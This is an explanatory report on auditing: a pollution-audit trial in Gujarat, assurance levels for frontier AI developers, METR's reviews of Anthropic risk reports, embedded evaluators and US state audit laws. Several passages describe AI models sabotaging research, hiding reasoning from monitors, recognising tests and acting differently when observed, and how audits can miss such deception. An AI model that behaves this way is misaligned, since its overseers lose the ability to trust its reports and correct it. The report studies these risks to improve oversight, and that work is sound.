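The trial is often relevant to arguments about who should pay auditors, but it did not test the source of payment alone. The new system also nearly doubled the fee, took away the factories' choice of auditor and introduced repeat measurements. Auditors might have become more honest because factories could no longer dismiss them, because they could afford to do the tests, or because someone might catch them lying. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed more groups of factories, such as one that still chose its auditors but had colleges repeat some of the measurements.

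Both groups of factories had audits, so the trial measured the benefit of better audits over bad ones. Since the regulator learned so little from the old reports, the difference between the groups may still be a fair guide to what a truthful audit adds compared with no audit.

The state adopted the reform in 2015. Factories pay for their own audits, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee, because software now assigns auditors at random and the price is fixed. The new guidelines also include random checks by independent technical staff, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* from the International Growth Centre, which supported the research. It is unclear whether the reform works as well across the state as the trial did in two cities, because the researchers were closely involved in running the trial.

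### What could carry over to AI audits

J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would work in other markets where companies hire their own auditors. This is plausible for the conflict of interest itself, because large platforms in the EU choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Random assignment would have prevented X from choosing a replacement for the auditor that had criticised it.

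But random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. A few accounting firms did most of the first platform audits, and many potential auditors also advise the companies they would have to examine. A complex AI system may also take months to understand, so changing auditors often could make audits worse. A central fund would avoid some of these problems, but it would not be enough for evaluators who work inside an AI company, because the company would still control what they can see.

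Repeat measurements work best when the audit consists of counting. For New York's hiring audits, a second body could obtain the original records from one in five employers and recalculate the selection rates. This would catch an auditor who had used only the most favorable rows of data. A second auditor could also check how often Facebook answered complaints within its own 72-hour limit. The company would have to keep the records and the version of the system that the first auditor examined.

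This method depends on agreement about what to measure. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their results suggested that the auditor was wrong. Two honest auditors of Amsterdam's welfare model could have reached opposite conclusions about the same applicants by choosing different measures of fairness. There is no accepted unit for measuring a platform's effect on elections, so paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would reward them for guessing what the second auditor will think.

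Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that punished violations. New York's audit law has no such limit, so there is less reason to expect that more honest auditing would change the hiring tools, although it would give applicants better information. Lawmakers could add a limit on the impact ratio, but they would first have to decide which groups and which measure it covers.

### Testing the effect of public naming

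Another Indian trial tests whether publicity adds anything to the information itself, a question that Gender Shades left open. In 2017 the state of Maharashtra began to rate factories from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest, based on the government's own measurements. IGC's *Clearing the air* describes a design in which some factories receive their rating privately and others have it published. Comparing the two groups would show whether public pressure reduces pollution more than learning the rating does alone.

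J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* describes a version with 700 factories, about half of which had their emissions publicised on a website, in advertisements and at press briefings. It lists the results as forthcoming. J-PAL reports that in the pilot, public ratings made the regulator more likely to send a factory a message that could lead to legal action. Publicity may therefore work partly by putting pressure on the regulator. If so, it would be less effective where no regulator has the power to act. A company that sells to the public or to other businesses, such as Microsoft, may also care more about its reputation than a factory does.

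### What other AI audits led to

Gender Shades is unusual among AI audits because someone later measured what it changed. Birhane and colleagues studied more broadly whether AI audits achieve their aims. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. The academic studies' stated aims were often modest. Among audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability", and few studies called for a specific change.

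Journalists' audits had the most visible consequences. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US government made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often achieved results through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities. Birhane and colleagues found that audits were more effective when they named a specific target and stated what should change. They considered this more important than whether the auditor had a contract with the company or whether the audit came before or after the system's release.

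These comparisons are less reliable than the Gujarat trial. The researchers selected ProPublica and The Markup because they were prominent, so less successful investigations by other journalists are missing. Consultancies keep much of their work confidential, so an audit that led a client to fix its product without publicity would appear to have achieved nothing. Raji, who led the follow-up to Gender Shades, is also one of the review's authors, and the review treats that audit as a leading example of success.

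It is also hard to tell which changes an audit caused. HireVue had begun phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA's audit, and Birhane and colleagues point out that the company announced the change after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The review also counts media coverage and new policies as effects. These may eventually reduce harm, but someone would have to measure what happened to the applicants, tenants or patients afterwards to find out.

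## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

Auditors can count the errors that hiring tools and face-analysis software make. They have much less to count at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the harms that worry people most have mostly not happened yet. A model might, for example, help criminals carry out a devastating cyberattack or secretly undermine its developer's safety research. Most assessments of these companies are voluntary, although Illinois will require outside audits of the largest ones from 2028, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

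### What an auditor would have to show

Suppose a developer claims to have controlled the risk that criminals will use its new model to break into hospital networks. An auditor would need evidence that the company had identified the likely threats, including who might attempt such an attack and which parts of it the model could do for them. The auditor would also need to know how capable the model is with its safeguards switched off, because an attacker might get around them or steal the model. The safeguards also need testing by people trying hard to defeat them.

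The company's decisions also have to depend on the results. If it has announced beforehand that it would delay releasing any model above a certain level of skill, an auditor can check whether a model exceeded that level and whether the company waited. Without a limit set in advance, the auditor would face the same problem as in Amsterdam.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. They think the auditor should examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk, a mistake they call an "abstraction error". For instance, the company may use a more dangerous model internally than the one it sells, or loosen a filter a week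 after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm once the company connects it to other software. The company may also protect its public product well but leave the model itself where thieves can copy it and run it without safeguards.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 rates how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. In principle, an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. The names of the levels make this easy to overlook, and a company could advertise a high level as if it were a good safety grade.

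| Level | Duration | Access and scope | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested mostly from the outside, plus some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, with partial access to the models' inner workings, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
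| 3: high | Several years | The whole company, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The whole company, examined by several independent teams with unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If a company runs a test of dangerous capabilities five times and reports only the most reassuring result, a level 1 auditor would probably miss this, because at that level the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, and so has a good chance of noticing. The level 2 auditor also verifies that the model being examined is the one customers use. A level 3 auditor tracks the company's use of computing power, which would reveal a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues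 designed level 4 for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the US and China.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The pollution trial in Gujarat offers some support for this rule.

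Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that endorsed Illinois's audit law, and several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies. They would benefit if the proposal succeeded, but they are frank about how little a level 1 audit can establish, and note that it would not count as an audit in some other fields.

### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds of access an auditor can have. An auditor with black-box access can send questions to a model and read its answers, much as a customer can. White-box access also lets the auditor modify the model and inspect the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access is anything between the two. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its training data,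 code, documentation and internal test results.

If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, an auditor with black-box access may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. White-box access can help the auditor find out. Auditors also need documents and interviews to learn who in the company can overrule the safety team, because access to the model doesn't reveal this. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter more. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing, and that they "need access to people, primarily".

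Brundage and colleagues reported that in December 2025 most evaluators still had only black-box access. A few had seen internal documents or a model's written reasoning, mainly in collaborations with government institutes. Even with this limited access, testers from the UK and US governments found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, reported that by May 2026 several companies were voluntarily letting some outside evaluators test models before release. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced much deeper access for one outside team.

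Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, since anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and details of its training are valuable to competitors. Auditors could reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or on its computers. Developers and researchers have also tried secure computing environments that hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

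### What a clean test result shows

Better access does not remove the statistical limits of testing. Suppose an auditor tests a safeguard 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1000

When *p* is 0.3%, this equals about 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses, and popular AI models are used far more than that. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. To lower the upper limit to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

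The calculation also assumes that each trial provides new information. If the auditor invented 50 situations and tested each 20 times, and the safeguard always behaves the same way in the same situation, there are effectively only 50 trials. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. An attacker looks for requests that work, rather than choosing them at random, and can keep trying. Even with random requests and a failure rate of only 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So auditors also need testers who search for failures as determinedly as an attacker would. Such a search can find a weakness that random trials would miss, but if it finds nothing, auditors have no formula for calculating the remaining failure rate.

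Models can also behave differently when they recognise the person testing them. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the nonprofit lab Transluce and elsewhere gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a prominent person in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and it scored other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. For one well-known Anthropic researcher, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points. Of 24 models from six families tested with that researcher's identity, 16 showed a statistically significant fall in confidence.

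An average shift of this size would not overturn most test results. The study mostly measured confidence and grading, so it does not show how much the rate of dangerous failures would change. Zhong and colleagues saw no obvious harm in the cases they tested. They were more worried that most newer models rarely mention the user's identity in their written reasoning, even when it affects their behaviour, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may miss the effect.

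Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples of ordinary use, which show how a model behaves now, and deliberate tests, which can reveal what it might do in situations that have not yet come up.

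### METR's review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, acting autonomously in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of future models or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review the argument. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first level 1 audits, though several of their co-authors work for METR.

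METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR assessed the report. From 20 August, METR had the full text, including the parts Anthropic planned to remove before publication. It also received a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of earlier test data, and written and spoken answers to its questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It then wanted to check for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review in late October.

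METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it had three significant disagreements with the reasoning:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might act on bad aims without ever putting them into words, particularly if training had discouraged it from expressing them.
- METR thought the model might recognise some tests of its behaviour as tests, which would make good results less reassuring.
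- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data.

None of these changed METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. This argument weakens as models improve, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to a much more capable model.

The review's most useful result came from a follow-up question about training. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put only negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning without changing its behavior. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have discovered this by testing the model from the outside. The correction also depended on Anthropic's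 willingness to look for evidence against its first answer, which a company that wanted to deceive METR could have simply repeated.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, after Anthropic dealt with many of the original problems. A reader who saw only the final count would underestimate how many problems the reviewers had found, but METR published both sets of numbers. The review records changes to Anthropic's report and some steps the company suggested for training future models, but no change to Opus 4 itself. It therefore shows that an outside review can correct a company's account of a risk, which is easier to demonstrate than a reduction in the risk.

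Anthropic's redactions were small and were marked in the public report. They concerned technical matters such as how the company filters training data. METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance between competition and transparency, and persuaded Anthropic to add some information about how the two models differed from earlier ones. Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked the review before publication but changed nothing.

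### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's later reviews were less favourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section of another Anthropic report on the risks of AI systems speeding up or automating AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents and imprecise questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Omitted evidence is harder for the public to notice than redacted evidence, because an omission leaves no visible gap.

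METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, assessing how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. The assessment was closer to level 2 in duration and access, though it addressed only one question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

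Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. This may well be true, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. But the same explanation would also cover ordinary trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects safety or a trade secret.

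METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, as they do when an accountant issues a disclaimer of opinion.

The public also learned of uncertainty that Anthropic's own publication had obscured. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators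 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numbers barely differ, but "not yet 2" sounds much more reassuring than "about 2", and only a reviewer with both versions could have noticed the discrepancy.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of that August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But a threshold no longer gives any warning if a company decides that it has not been reached because the risk still seems low.

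Audit material withheld from the public can still be shared with others. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could also read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. This second review would help most with evidence like Anthropic's, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

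### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to make a slowdown verifiable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would go first. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

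Chiodo called the plan "extremely naive". He expects that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to Friday staff drinks will make friends there and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also objected to the company's right to make redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The promise not to redact unfavourable findings did not reassure Edwards, because she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

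The objection about capture is serious, but it conflicts with Chiodo's own advice that auditors need access to people above all. Evaluators need to meet staff to learn what the documents leave out, but daily contact may lead them to share the staff's assumptions. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators or letting several organisations work separately. METR published unfavourable conclusions in May and November after working with Anthropic for more than a year, which is some evidence against capture, but it had done most of that work before its staff moved in.

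Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) answers critics of redaction with much the same argument that Brundage and colleagues use to defend confidentiality, that evaluators can read what the public cannot and publish "reasoned conclusions". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. The November assessment suggests that Anthropic has kept this promise, but also that the critics were partly right. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence for them, which makes the conclusions much less persuasive.

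More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. It lists five conditions they consider necessary for embedded evaluation to be credible. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades audit. Many of the other signatories work for evaluators, which would gain from the access they demand. The table compares the five conditions with Anthropic's arrangements. It draws on accounts by METR and Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's announcements (including *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

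| Condition in the letter | At Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, and their pay does not depend on what they find | METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models |
| Several organisations take part and can disagree in public | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture |
| The company may redact only to protect critical interests, within a time limit | For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
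| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system of funding |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access similar to an employee's |

The biggest difference is that the letter would allow much less redaction than METR's agreement did. Accenture may also have difficulty meeting the first condition, that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so readers of its evaluations should know how much of that work involves Claude. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This could pay for far more assessment than METR can do, but it would also tie the two companies closely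 together.

Embedded evaluators also have no power to make a company stop anything. Amodei compared his proposal to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says that Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law, responded that bank examiners can order a bank to end an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers. In her view, evaluators whom the company selects, and whose conclusions it can ignore, would look much like an internal compliance department. She also conceded that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and have been accused of being too close to the banks, so even real power would not remove the danger of capture. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but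 said they can force a company to make an informed decision.

It is doubtful whether embedded evaluators could do the job for which Amodei proposed them. A company that secretly broke a promise to slow down would hide its training runs. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, auditors can expect to detect large hidden runs only at level 3 or above, and in January Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 at best. Until then, six evaluators at Anthropic would have to rely partly on the company's own account of how it uses its computers, and they would learn nothing about whether its competitors had slowed down.

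## US state laws on frontier AI audits

No law currently requires Anthropic to give outside evaluators access. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028. The bill, SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In September California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to be audited. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any of these laws.

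### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model needs a yearly audit if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer below that threshold would not need an audit, even if it had spent billions on training.

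From 2028, these large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten topics for it, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risks of models it uses internally. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

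The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover. It may also exclude an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step, because a human is supervising the model.

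### Following a weak framework

The Act calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". One requirement is that the developer comply with its own framework, so the auditor checks whether it has. The auditor also checks whether the framework covers all ten topics, whether the developer has published the required documents and whether it has made materially misleading statements about its risks. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

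The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to be about compliance.

Suppose two developers each test a new model on 20 simulated attacks against hospital networks. The first has promised in its framework to delay release if more than 15 attacks succeed. Twelve succeed, so it publishes an accurate summary and releases the model. The second has promised to delay release if more than three succeed. Four succeed, but it releases the model anyway. The auditor would report that only the first developer complied. The state's Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million from the second developer but not the first, even though the first developer's model succeeded in three times as many attacks.

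The Act therefore penalizes developers for breaking the commitments in their frameworks but not for committing to too little, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague. A developer that expects to exceed its limit can also raise the limit if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders could object to the change, but the auditor would judge later releases against the new limit.

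Some parts of the Act could indirectly lead auditors to consider whether the framework is adequate. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, and how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. If a company commits to a demanding standard or to thorough outside tests, the auditor can check whether it kept that commitment. However, the Act only requires a description of the company's approach, which could be to do very little. Large platforms in the EU also set many of the benchmarks they are audited against, but the Digital Services Act at least requires them to take effective measures against risks, while auditors in Illinois have no such requirement to apply.

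### The auditor, the report and the fines

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, for example, could audit Anthropic while the two companies are investing in evaluation together. An auditor's hope of being hired again the next year probably does not count as a financial interest, although it is the most common reason for auditors to be lenient.

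The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, but no state body approves auditors. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established in finance but hardly exist for frontier AI. The Act does not specify how much assurance the audit must provide, so a few weeks of reading documents might be enough.

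The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to prove later what a document contained. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that "materials" covers them.

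The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information examined and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

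State officials may not see the full report either. They can ask for access, but the Act grants it "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a very similar audit clause with the same retention period. It would have given the state's Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex's bill summary. In Illinois, an official who suspects that a redaction hides an embarrassing finding may have only the company's description to rely on.

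The state law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 6% under the Digital Services Act. The state law sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

Illinois built its law on two earlier ones, California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws have much the same definitions and structure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says such laws generally require reports on models, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois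 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement.

California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors from January 2026. A draft of SB 53 also included yearly audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, but the final law left them out. The draft delayed this requirement to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

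*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. It argues that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose evidence, which governments can check and use to write better rules later. This is a reasonable argument for not yet writing a specific limit into law, such as three successful attacks, but a less convincing one for having no auditor, because unverified disclosures are poor evidence. The report itself recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the California Office of Emergency Services.

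Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. The level of detail will matter a great deal to future auditors, who could easily check a promise to delay release after more than three successful attacks but could not test a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards". But if breaking the framework is illegal, a detailed one exposes the company to more penalties, so companies are unlikely to volunteer the detail.

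### Registering auditors before anyone needs them

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore misleading. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

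SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs enough experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in its reports. An organisation designated for its expertise in assessing risks should be able to judge whether a limit of 15 successful attacks is too high, but no developer has to consult one.

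AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting any audit the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not negotiate a job with a company they are auditing. An earlier draft would have also banned them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version seems to let them accept a job the day after it ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules.

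Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois will require audits from the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, a year before California's register has to open. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have no official credential, and developers will have to decide for themselves who is competent.

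### Bills that would go further

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois, but their frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). For "very large" developers, licensed verification organisations would also assess whether the framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, writes Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill. Illinois does not require this assessment, in which the organisations could reject the limit of 15 attacks from the earlier example.

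Someone would still have to decide what "adequate" means. If developers can choose among the licensed organisations, a lenient one may attract more customers, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the government grants licences. An assessor could also approve a framework without testing every model released under it. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, is therefore too generous in comparing this kind of verification to an "independent crash test", which measures what happens to the car. The comparison appears in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier draft of the bill.

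OpenAI announced in September that it supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further progress in September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

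In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a tougher bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. In her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), she argues that SB 53 leaves the public dependent on what companies volunteer. It is unclear, for instance, whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for a mandatory report, even the "OpenAI-Hugging Face attack", in which OpenAI was involved in an attack on another AI company. AB 1 would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers, require developers to assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally, and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

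AB 1 would address two of the criticisms of Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, because the company would no longer select its evaluators and a public body could act in an emergency. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill on the expectation that its drafters will fix some technical problems, and notes that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations.

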